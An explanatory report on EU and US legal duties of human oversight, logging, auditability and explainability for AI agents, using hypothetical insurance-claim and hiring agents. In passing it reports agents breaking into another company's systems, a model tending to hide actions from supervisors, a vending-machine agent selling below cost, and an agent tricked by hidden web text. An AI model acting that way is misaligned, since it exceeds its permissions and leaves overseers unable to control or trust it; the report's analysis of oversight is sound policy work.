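# Human oversight, logging, auditability and explainability duties for AI agents: what the law requires, what it leaves out and why that matters

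## What are these duties, and what changes when the system is an agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions through other software, with limited human involvement. Businesses use agents for customer support, research, sales and office administration. Four kinds of duty affect whether anyone can control an agent while it works and find out afterwards what it did. Human oversight lets a person follow what the system does and approve, correct or stop its actions. Logging automatically records those actions. Auditability lets someone other than the operator use the records to check what happened, and explainability gives the people concerned accurate reasons for the result. As of December 2026, few laws impose any of these duties specifically for agents. Laws that do impose them usually do so because of what the system is for, and some of the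 most important provisions have passed but do not apply yet.

### Agents, tool calls and runs

There is no generally accepted definition of an agent. The European Commission, in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, finds broad agreement only that an agent takes in information from its environment and acts in ways that may change it. The OECD, in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?*, distinguishes "AI agents" from "agentic AI", by which it means several coordinated agents that divide up a task and work on it for longer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) needed a working test because it catalogues 30 products on the market. To qualify, a product had to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal by planning (in practice, by making at least three tool calls on its own), be able to change things on a computer, and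 handle loosely worded instructions.

A tool call is a request from the agent to another program. It names a tool, such as "send e-mail", and supplies the details, such as the address and the text. The agent can affect the world only through these requests, so each one is an opportunity to intervene. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes software that checks every call against the organisation's rules before the call runs, then allows it, denies it or holds it until a person approves.

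A run is everything the agent does from receiving a task to finishing or stopping. Within a run, the agent repeats a cycle that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) breaks into gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. One consequence, according to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), is that the same agent can take different paths through the same task in different runs, because the language model picks each step as it goes. Another is that the significance of a step depends on what came before it. For example, sending an e-mail to an outside address is routine, but not if the agent has just opened a customer's medical file. An agent's instructions are therefore a poor guide to what it did in a particular run.

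The EU AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional.

### The four duties in one insurance claim

In a hypothetical case, a customer of a home insurer claims 4,000 euros for water damage. The insurer's agent reads the claim and makes 40 tool calls, which include looking up the policy, running the customer's photographs through an image-analysis program and requesting a fraud score from an outside company. It then refuses the claim, sends the letter and closes the file. If the insurer bought the agent from a software company that sells it under its own name, the software company is the provider and the insurer is the deployer.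 An insurer that built the agent itself would be both.

The case is somewhat ahead of ordinary practice. Nearly two-thirds of the 347 European insurers that answered EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) were using generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. But the technology already exists. Staufer and colleagues found six business products whose agents can start work when an e-mail arrives or a database changes, and finish the task with no human involved.

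| Duty | What it would produce for this claim | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | The proposed refusal, in front of a named claims supervisor who has the time and authority to change it or stop the agent | The claims supervisor |
| Logging | A time-ordered record of the 40 tool calls, with what the agent sent and what came back | The insurer's own staff first, and later anyone who investigates |
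| Auditability | Evidence that lets someone other than the insurer test whether the agent read the right policy and whether similar claims met the same treatment | The auditor and the insurance regulator |
| Explainability | The true ground of refusal in plain words, with enough detail for the customer to contest it | The customer, and the claims supervisor who must judge the refusal |

An insurer can meet one of these duties and fail the others. It may store a perfect record of all 40 calls and have nobody open it until the customer complains, which is logging without oversight. It may have an employee approve every call, including the request for the fraud score, but if the outside company keeps its scoring method secret, the employee still cannot tell the customer why the score was high. A language model can also write a fluent letter explaining the refusal even if the run left no record,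 and then no one can check whether the reasons it gives played any part in the decision.

Logging and auditability are easier to confuse. A log might show a fraud score of 82 at call 31 and a refusal at call 40 without showing whether the score was the reason for the refusal. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record without that kind of link cannot establish a legal finding, however well it is protected against tampering. Auditability therefore requires a record, but having one is not enough.

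European insurance regulators already treat the duties as distinct and, to some extent, as substitutes. The *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) from EIOPA, the EU authority that coordinates national insurance supervisors, accepts that firms cannot fully explain how some systems that process images or text reach a result. If no suitable alternative exists, the firm may compensate with other measures, such as more human oversight. Extra oversight may catch a wrong refusal, but it doesn't tell a customer why they were refused. EIOPA also expects explanations to vary with the recipient. Authorities and auditors should be able to get a comprehensive account of how the system works, while customers who ask should be told, in simple and non-technical language, how it influenced a decision that materially affects them.

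Products on the market are similarly uneven. Of the 30 agents Staufer and colleagues catalogued, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them, but only 10 gave detailed traces of their actions. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only notified users once they had reached a usage limit. Four worked autonomously with no documented stop function. The figures come from public documents up to the end of 2025, not from tests, so some products may have had functions that their makers didn't describe. A deployer can also add its own logging to a product that has none.

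### From advice to action

Suppose the same insurer had used an older kind of system that reads the claim and returns a suspicion score. A claims handler would see the score, open the file and decide. Nothing would happen to the customer until the handler acted, and the handler could be asked for reasons. Much AI regulation assumes this arrangement. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the EU AI Act in particular assumes systems with stable risks and clearly divided human responsibilities, and that agents strain those assumptions.

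An agent's actions take effect at once. The refusal letter reaches the customer, and the closed file disappears from staff work lists. A supervisor who reviews the case the next morning is correcting an existing decision rather than making one.

Some actions cannot be undone. The insurer can reopen the file and pay, but it cannot recall personal data that the agent sent to the fraud-score company, or undo the loan that the customer took out in the meantime to repair the floor. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that two standard safety devices are less effective here. A rollback requires a safe earlier state to return to, and an automatic kill switch works only if someone foresaw the event that should trigger it. For irreversible steps, approval beforehand is much more useful than review afterwards.

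Errors also build up over a run. If every tool call has the same independent chance p of being right, a run of n calls is free of error with probability p^n. For p = 0.99 and n = 40 this is about 0.67, so roughly one claim in three would contain at least one mistake. Raising p to 0.999 increases the probability to 0.96, but over 400 calls it falls back to 0.67. In practice, many errors do no harm, or the agent notices and repairs them. But real errors are not independent, and this can make matters worse. If the image-analysis program misdates the damage at call 6, every later call starts from the wrong date. Each one looks correct given its inputs, so a person who reads only the final step will find a consistent file.

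Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment that shows the pattern in a small, real business. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for about a month. The agent found suppliers and tracked demand competently, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked for them, and ended with a loss, though no single sale was a disaster. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices and then lost more than 1,000 dollars at the *Wall Street Journal*. Current models are considerably more capable than the ones in these trials, but companies also give them longer tasks.

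The developer of the language model, the seller of the agent, the image-analysis firm, the fraud-score firm and the insurer all have systems involved in the refusal. Each company holds part of the record and may have commercial reasons to keep it private. Staufer and colleagues observe that when a business configures an agent on someone else's platform, the platform cannot anticipate every use and the business cannot inspect the model. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists transparency across such chains of companies among the compliance problems specific to agents. EIOPA places final responsibility on the insurer, whoever developed the system, and advises it to obtain what it needs from suppliers through contract clauses, external audits and its own testing.

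Finally, an agent can complete a task without a person seeing any single step. Someone has to arrange for human review, and that takes time. At half a minute per call, reading the 40 calls takes twenty minutes, perhaps as long as handling the claim by hand. Gardhouse and colleagues concede that effective oversight can reduce an agent's ability to work alone, which is what makes it worth buying. Any oversight duty therefore has to specify which steps a person must see, which is hardly an issue when a system produces one score and stops.

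### Statutes, guidance and other sources of obligation

A statutory duty is one that legislation or binding rules impose and that a regulator or court can enforce. Much of what organisations read about supervising and logging agents does not set out statutory duties.

Guidance is an authority's advice on good practice or on how to comply with existing law. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's digital ministry presents the governance framework the country launched in January 2026 as guidance to organisations. In the framework, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether the oversight still works. An insurer would not break the law merely by ignoring this advice. However, guidance can also explain law that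 is binding. EIOPA states that its Opinion creates no new requirements, but the Opinion interprets directives and regulations that already oblige insurers to keep orderly records and maintain internal controls, and national supervisors can enforce those obligations. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur notes that the Commission's guidelines on what counts as an AI system under the AI Act are not legally binding either.

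Technical standards supply the engineering detail that statutes leave out. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus that amended the AI Act in July 2026, describes standards as technical solutions that help providers of high-risk systems comply. Its preamble also lists the late preparation of standards among the reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Industry has a large part in writing them, since most members of the responsible European committee come from companies, according to Gardhouse and colleagues.

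Contracts bind the companies that sign them. The insurer can negotiate access to the factors behind each fraud score, but the customer is not a party to the contract and ordinarily has no right to see them. Companies also have their own reasons to oversee agents and keep logs. In *Governance of Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown advises companies to require approval before an agent takes an action that could cause irreversible harm, and to log the agent's behaviour, partly because an auditable record helps to show a regulator that the company acted reasonably.

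Voluntary commitments are promises that a company makes without being legally required to. Some help companies show that they comply with binding legal duties. For example, developers of general-purpose AI models, the broad models on which most agents run, can choose to follow the EU's Code of Practice and use it to show compliance. Others are set out in a company's own published safety framework, which the company can usually change at will.

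A careful insurer might do everything in the table even if no statute required it. The form of the obligation matters when an insurer is unwilling, because the customer and the regulator then need a right that does not depend on the insurer's consent.

### Three ways a duty can be absent

People who say the law does not require oversight of agents may mean any of three things, some of which have wider implications than others.

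The EU AI Act neither defines agents nor treats them as a separate category. The European Commission holds that the Act's general definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model cover agents, so its ordinary rules still apply to them. But the Act lacks a set of duties written with long runs, tool calls and chains of suppliers in mind.

They may mean that a general law exists but covers only some uses. The AI Act's oversight and logging duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on the use its provider intends. EIOPA explains that the high-risk entry for insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. That entry does not cover refusing a home claim. Unless another entry covers the agent, the Act does not require the insurer to log the 40 calls or have anyone review the refusal. The insurer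 must still comply with general insurance law and may have to tell the customer that they are dealing with an AI system.

Or they may mean that a duty has been enacted but does not yet apply. If the agent were pricing life insurance, it would be on the list, but the insurer would still owe none of the high-risk duties today. The AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the start of those duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for other high-risk systems, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. A life insurer that buys a pricing agent now can read in the statute what it will owe and when. Those dates don't affect the home insurer unless lawmakers also expand the list to cover its agent.

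## What does the EU AI Act require of agents, and from when?

The European Commission reads the EU AI Act's general definitions as covering agents, so one agent can create two sets of duties. The agent as a whole is an AI system, and the duties of its provider and deployer depend on what it is for. The language model inside it is usually a general-purpose AI model, and the duties of the model's developer depend mainly on how capable the model is.

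*AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that legislators left agents out deliberately, because they wanted a definition that would not need revising whenever the technology changed. Their definition refers to "varying levels of autonomy" and to outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments", which fits a program that sends letters and closes files. The Commission, however, describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary". Its AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act, has invited bids for technical work that includes evaluating the safety and security of agents.

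### Which agents are high-risk?

The Act's rules on oversight, logging and instructions apply only to high-risk systems, which Article 6 defines in two ways. Article 6(1) covers a system that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the law requires an outside body to assess that product before sale. Article 6(2) covers a system that its provider intends for a use listed in Annex III, which names particular uses within eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. An office agent is far more likely to have a use on that list than to form part of a regulated product.

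The Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. This creates a problem with agents that can do almost any office task, because a software company could sell one without mentioning hiring in the brochure and still let customers use it for hiring. Gardhouse and colleagues say it is unsettled whether the provider's description is enough to keep an agent out of the high-risk category, or whether authorities may look at how customers actually use it.

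The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would close much of this gap. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not protect a provider whose advertising promoted it.

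These guidelines still appear to be a draft in early December 2026. The European Commission published them on 19 May. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission then extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the authorities that enforce the Act will probably use it as their starting point.

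Adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the high-risk list. The European Commission reasons that a person's involvement does not change what the system is for, and that the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so oversight cannot also exempt them. Article 6(3) does exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk if it does one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past human decisions without replacing them, or prepares material for someone else's assessment. The exemption never applies if the system profiles people, meaning that it evaluates them by automated processing of their personal data. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before sale and register the system in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*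 (2026), the AI Omnibus, shortened the registration form but kept the requirement to register.

Under the draft guidelines, the European Commission would assess several agents as one system if their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, so a provider could not avoid the high-risk category just by dividing the work into harmless tasks. For example, an agent that reads CVs, another that scores them and a third that drafts the rejections would together form one high-risk system. An agent that only books a room after the recruiter has chosen whom to interview could still qualify for the exemption, provided that it is genuinely separate and nothing it produces influences the choice.

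### The same software in claims and in hiring

Annex III does not cover the home insurer's claims agent, because its insurance entry covers only "risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons" in life and health insurance. On a plain reading, Annex III would not cover an agent that refused claims on life policies either, because that agent would decide claims rather than price cover.

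Companies still dispute the scope of the entry. PensionsEurope (2026), an association of pension funds, objected that the draft guidelines included personal pension products, which the Act does not mention. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* points out that a life or health insurance pricing system stays high-risk even if it also detects fraud, whereas the entry on credit scoring has an exception for fraud detection. The list also covers systems that public authorities use to grant or deny essential assistance, so an agent that refused a housing benefit could be high-risk even though the one that refused the home insurance claim was not.

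The home insurer might still owe high-risk duties because of how the software company sells the agent. If the company advertises it for any office process and does not exclude hiring or credit scoring, the draft guidelines would classify the agent itself as high-risk. The insurer would then be the deployer of a high-risk system, even though it used the agent only for home claims. A provider can avoid this by stating clear limits on the agent's use in all its materials, and most will have good reason to do so.

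Now suppose the insurer gives the same agent 500 job applications. The agent reads each one, runs checks, requests a score from an outside company, sends a refusal and closes the file. The tool calls are much the same as before, but Annex III lists systems for recruitment or selection, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* puts recruitment agents in the same category. Because scoring applicants is profiling, the Article 6(3) exemption cannot apply.

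The provider's duties fall on whoever chose the new use. If the software company sells the agent for hiring, the company has them. If it sold the agent only for claims and the insurer used it on job applications, Article 25 makes the insurer the provider of a high-risk system. The AI Omnibus then requires the software company to give the insurer technical documents, known failure modes and access for testing, unless the company clearly specified that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system. An insurer that ignored such a restriction would be legally responsible for the design of software it did not write and perhaps could not inspect.

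### What the provider must build

The Omnibus left the wording of Articles 12, 13, 14, 19 and 26 unchanged. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with the amendments marked.

Article 12 requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, helping the provider monitor it after sale, or helping the deployer monitor it in use. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, including the time of each use and the people who verified the result. The Act does not mention tool calls, so the provider of a hiring agent must decide for itself whether to record every request the agent sends and every reply, or only some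 of them. Draft technical standards on logging are supposed to help with this.

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures and, where relevant, explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs. This information goes to the deployer, so a rejected applicant who wants reasons has to rely on Article 86 of the Act or on data protection law.

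Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 14(4) lists five things that the provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | An example from hiring |
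|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The recruiter knows that the agent often misreads foreign qualifications, and notices when rejections jump from 60% to 95% |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | The recruiter reads some rejected applications before looking at their scores |
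| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter can tell whether a score of 40 means a weak candidate or an unreadable file |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter puts a rejected candidate back on the shortlist |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state | The recruiter halts the run before more letters go out and can see which ones have gone |

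Article 14 requires people to approve an agent's actions in advance only for remote biometric identification, where in most cases at least two competent people must confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. For a hiring agent, the provider decides whether the risks call for approval before each rejection, a daily review or something lighter, and must be able to defend that choice to an authority. Article 14 sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors, and it would take experiments to find out whether overseers with these abilities do catch them.

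Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The software company will probably hold most of the logs if the agent runs on its servers, but may hold none if the agent runs on the insurer's computers. Under Article 21, an authority can obtain the logs a provider controls by making a reasoned request, so the Act provides some auditability. These articles don't give a rejected applicant the same right.

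Another difficulty is that the outside company that scores applicants may have records that explain more than the agent's own. The amended Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of tools, models and services. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model.

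### What the deployer must do

Article 26 gives the insurer, as a deployer, a considerably shorter list of duties. The insurer must take measures to ensure that it uses the agent according to the provider's instructions. Under Article 26(2), it must also assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. In the hiring case, assigning a junior employee who has no authority to overturn a rejection would not meet this requirement.

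Article 26(5) requires the insurer to monitor the agent on the basis of the instructions. If the insurer has reason to think the agent presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authority, and suspend use. It must also report serious incidents. Under Article 26(6), it must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, as the provider must. Insurers already have to follow financial rules on internal governance, so under Article 26 they fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with those rules, and must store the logs with their other regulatory records.

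Logs kept for only six months may be gone before a dispute begins. For example, a rejected applicant might first suspect discrimination a year later, when a former employee speaks out. The insurer could answer that it kept the logs for the statutory minimum, and the applicant would have to argue that a longer period was appropriate for hiring. How the missing logs affect a lawsuit depends partly on the new Product Liability Directive and on national rules of evidence.

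A provider or deployer that breaches these duties can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For an insurer with a turnover of 2 billion euros, the maximum would be 60 million euros. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever figure is lower. National authorities will handle most cases, but the AI Omnibus makes the AI Office solely responsible for systems whose provider also developed the underlying model or belongs to the same group as its developer, with some exceptions for areas that already have their own supervisors. So if a model developer sold the hiring agent directly, the AI Office would supervise the developer, while a national authority would supervise the insurer that used the agent.

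### When the duties start

None of the duties in Articles 12 to 14, 19 and 26 applies yet. The Omnibus postponed them by 16 months for Annex III systems and by a year for systems in regulated products. Besides the late standards, its preamble cites late guidance, the slow creation of national authorities and the unjustified extra costs that companies were expected to face under the old dates. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, shows which parts of the Act apply in the meantime.

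| Date | What starts to apply | What it means for agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, and the duty to support staff's AI literacy | No agent may harmfully manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose AI models | Developers of the most capable models must assess the risks of agentic use |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, including transparency under Article 50 | People dealing with an agent must be able to learn that it is an AI system, unless this is obvious |
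| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-generated intimate and child abuse material, and marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August 2026 | Older agents that generate content must mark it |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses | The hiring agent needs logs and human oversight |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products | The same duties reach, for example, an agent that is a safety component of a medical device |

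The Omnibus also weakened the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which matters for oversight. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they need only take measures to support its development. Article 26(2) has a stricter requirement that overseers be competent, but it will apply only to high-risk systems, from December 2027.

Some agents may escape the high-risk duties even after that date. The Act exempts systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. According to the preamble to the AI Omnibus, the exemption depends on when the first unit went on the market. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a hiring agent before the duties apply, it may keep selling copies without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Companies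 update agents often, which should limit the exemption's effect, and replacing the language model would probably count as a significant change. But the preamble gives no test for this, so a provider could dispute it.

### Duties on the developer of the model

The Act's most developed rules on agentic risk already apply to the companies that build language models. They cover general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models so capable that they could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission can designate others. The Commission says that its decision to designate a model can depend on the model's autonomy and ability to use tools.

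Developers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which Gardhouse and colleagues analyse, sets out how. Developers that follow it must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. They must test the model with single questions and also with the tools and supporting software that would turn it into an agent. They must consider the model's ability to evade human oversight, and how much oversight it will have in use, as possible sources of risk. If the risk is unacceptable, they must restrict or withhold the model. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the Code creates a presumption of conformity, but the preamble to the AI Omnibus states that codes of practice do not have that effect.

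These duties could make the hiring agent safer in some respects. If tests before release show that a model tends to hide its actions from supervisors, the developer can correct this for every agent built on it. But the Code contains almost nothing about supervising an agent at work. Gardhouse and colleagues find a brief reference to making the model's reasoning transparent, but no provisions on oversight protocols or emergency stops. The model duties also don't require a record of how the agent handled a particular job application. Unfair rejections may not count as a systemic risk, because discrimination is not among the four risks that developers must always consider.

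### Does the Act fit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14(4) makes two doubtful assumptions: that an overseer can follow an agent's behaviour in real time, and that someone can halt or reverse its actions. Stopping the hiring agent cannot recall rejections it has already sent, and can make things worse if, for example, the agent has withdrawn a job advertisement but not yet confirmed the chosen candidate. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, add that Article 14 relies too heavily on human attention, when control of agents also depends on anomaly detection and automated logging. This criticism is somewhat unfair to the Act as a whole, because Article 12 requires logging, but neither article requires software that raises an alarm.

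Article 14 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of ...", so a provider that gives its agent more freedom must also provide stronger oversight. The phrase "safe state" also supports a demanding reading. If no safe state exists once a rejection letter has gone out, the provider can create one earlier by holding letters in a queue until a recruiter releases them. On this reading, an agent that performs irreversible actions without such a checkpoint fails Article 14, and the difficulty of stopping it is a design fault rather than a gap in the law. No court has yet considered the point, and a provider could argue that the words "appropriate and proportionate" allow it to do less.

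A second complaint, from Gardhouse and colleagues, is that providers must design oversight measures but the Act does not clearly oblige deployers to put them into practice. They read Article 26 as requiring little more than competent staff, passive monitoring and suspension when a risk appears. That reading is probably too narrow. Article 26(1) obliges deployers to follow the instructions for use, which must describe the oversight measures, and Article 26(3) refers to deployers "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". But they are right that the deployer's duty is only as strong as the provider's instructions. A company selling a recruitment agent has little incentive to require in its instructions that a recruiter read every rejection.

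To explain an agent's limits to a deployer, the provider has to understand the underlying model, but Gardhouse and colleagues consider the disclosures that the Act requires from model developers too general for this. They also doubt that the accuracy figures required by Article 15 mean much for open-ended tasks. A provider can measure how often software reads a diploma correctly, but accuracy is harder to define for a shortlist of candidates because there may be no single correct one.

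*AI Agents Under EU Law* concentrates on what happens after the provider has assessed the agent. For most Annex III uses, the provider carries out this assessment before sale, without an outside body. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, except for changes that the provider planned and documented in advance. But an agent's behaviour can change after the assessment even if nobody modifies its software. If the hiring agent keeps notes from earlier runs, it might record that managers rejected several people with career breaks and start giving such applicants lower scores.

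*AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. Gardhouse and colleagues think the rules fit agents badly, but this paper holds that the Act already addresses the risks in principle and is strict enough to keep untraceable agents off the market for high-risk uses. Providers still lack an agreed way to tell expected adaptation from substantial modification. Article 12 helps to some extent, because it requires logs that help identify situations that may result in such a modification. A provider could also limit what the agent remembers, or repeat the original tests on it every month.

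Technical standards could supply much of the missing detail. Gardhouse and Oueslati recommend standards that explain how to oversee autonomous agents, manage data that an agent collects continuously, and measure performance on open-ended tasks. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirement. One draft standard covers logging, transparency and human oversight together, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that the standards bodies have recognised that agents need particular attention.

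European Parliament Research reports that the bodies responsible for the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on providers' quality management. A provider designing a hiring agent for December 2027 must still interpret Article 14 largely by itself. Finished standards would clarify the provider's duties, but they cannot add deployers' duties to Article 26 or home insurance claims to Annex III.

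## What does United States law require?

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU AI Act. As of December 2026, no federal statute in force requires businesses in general to supervise an AI agent, log what it does, let outsiders check the log or explain the result. Existing duties come from laws on particular industries and from a few states. The largest AI developers have made voluntary promises to the White House, and a bill before Congress would require some consumer agents to keep records.

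### Federal law in force

The E-SIGN Act of 2000, which made electronic signatures and contracts legally valid, comes closest of any federal statute to describing an AI agent. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start or answer a transaction "without review or action by an individual at the time". A contract is not invalid merely because such a program helped to form it, provided that the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The Act was meant to ensure that automated contracts were valid, and it doesn't require anyone to watch the program or record its steps.

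The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 coordinates federal research and places no duties on companies that use AI, though later bills borrow its definition of AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices. If a retailer told customers that a person reviews every refused refund, but let its AI agent refuse refunds without that review, it would risk an FTC case. Without that promise, the retailer would have no specific federal duty to provide the review.

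Other federal rules apply to an agent because of the work it does. A lender must give reasons for refusing credit, and a securities firm must keep records of its business, whether a person or an agent does the work. The HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals and health insurers to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems holding electronic patient data, so a hospital whose agent opens patient files needs some record of that activity. The rule does not cover a home insurer's agent that reads photographs of water damage.

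Congress has considered many AI bills but has not passed a general AI law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had broken into another company's systems. The U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists no other sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Commerce Committee. Much of the bill concerns competition. It would require large online platforms to let people use agents of their choice, on the same terms as if they were using the platform themselves.

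Sen. Warner's office had already published a discussion draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), in June. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine analysed the bill as introduced and describes the same main parts, including the duty to keep records and the FTC register.

The draft covers a "custodial user agent", meaning software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform "in a transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. An agent that orders shoes from a large online retailer for its owner could qualify. The home insurer's claims agent would not, because it works for the insurer and in its files.

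Some consumer agents may also fall outside the bill. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it does not address agents that control a user's browser and visit a site as if they were the user. Such agents don't need the separate entrance the bill would create for registered agents, so their providers may have little reason to register.

Under the draft, a covered agent must "maintain real-time records of actions taken on the user's behalf" and make them available to the user on request. If the shopping agent ordered the same shoes twice, the user could obtain a record of both orders. "Real-time" presumably means that the agent must record each action as it happens, so the provider could not comply by reconstructing the record after a complaint.

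This logging duty is narrow. It covers the agent's actions but does not mention the information the agent relied on or its reasons, so the record might not show why the agent ordered twice. The draft sets no minimum period for keeping records. The user would have a right to see them, but the retailer, who may be the other party to the dispute, would not. The FTC would have to assess compliance regularly, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would have to identify or develop standards for, among other things, "auditable records" of agents' actions. Those standards might eventually make the records useful to outsiders.

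The duty also has an exception for records that the user has "previously directed a custodial user agent to delete". There is a good privacy reason for this, since a complete record could reveal what a person bought, read and wrote. But deletion could also destroy evidence. A user who deletes the records in March may be unable to reconstruct a disputed payment in May, and someone who used an agent to cheat a seller could erase the record of it.

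A provider might even invite every new customer to turn on automatic deletion. Under the draft, contracts, terms of service and user consent cannot waive the agent's duties, so the FTC could argue that a standing deletion order amounts to a waiver. The provider could reasonably reply that the text expressly lets users order deletion. Congress could avoid the dispute by letting users delete most records but requiring the provider to keep payment records for a fixed time.

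Before an agent could use a platform's new interface, its provider would have to register with the FTC. The FTC could let providers register by attesting that they comply, and it or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. On this wording, an agent might operate for months before anyone outside the company examined it. The FTC would presume that a certified provider had complied unless evidence showed otherwise (a rebuttable presumption). It could also remove providers from the register. When setting fines, it would count each affected user as a separate violation, so failing to keep records for 10,000 users would be 10,000 violations.

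The draft does not require a person to approve any purchase, though users can revoke an agent's authority. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill does not settle when an agent's action legally binds its user, or who bears the loss if the agent misreads an instruction or is tricked by hidden text on a web page. The firm's example is a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected, a mistake the bill would not assign to anyone even though the record would show the booking.

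### Three bills about frontier models

The other leading federal proposals target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would require an ordinary business to supervise an agent it had bought or log the agent's actions.

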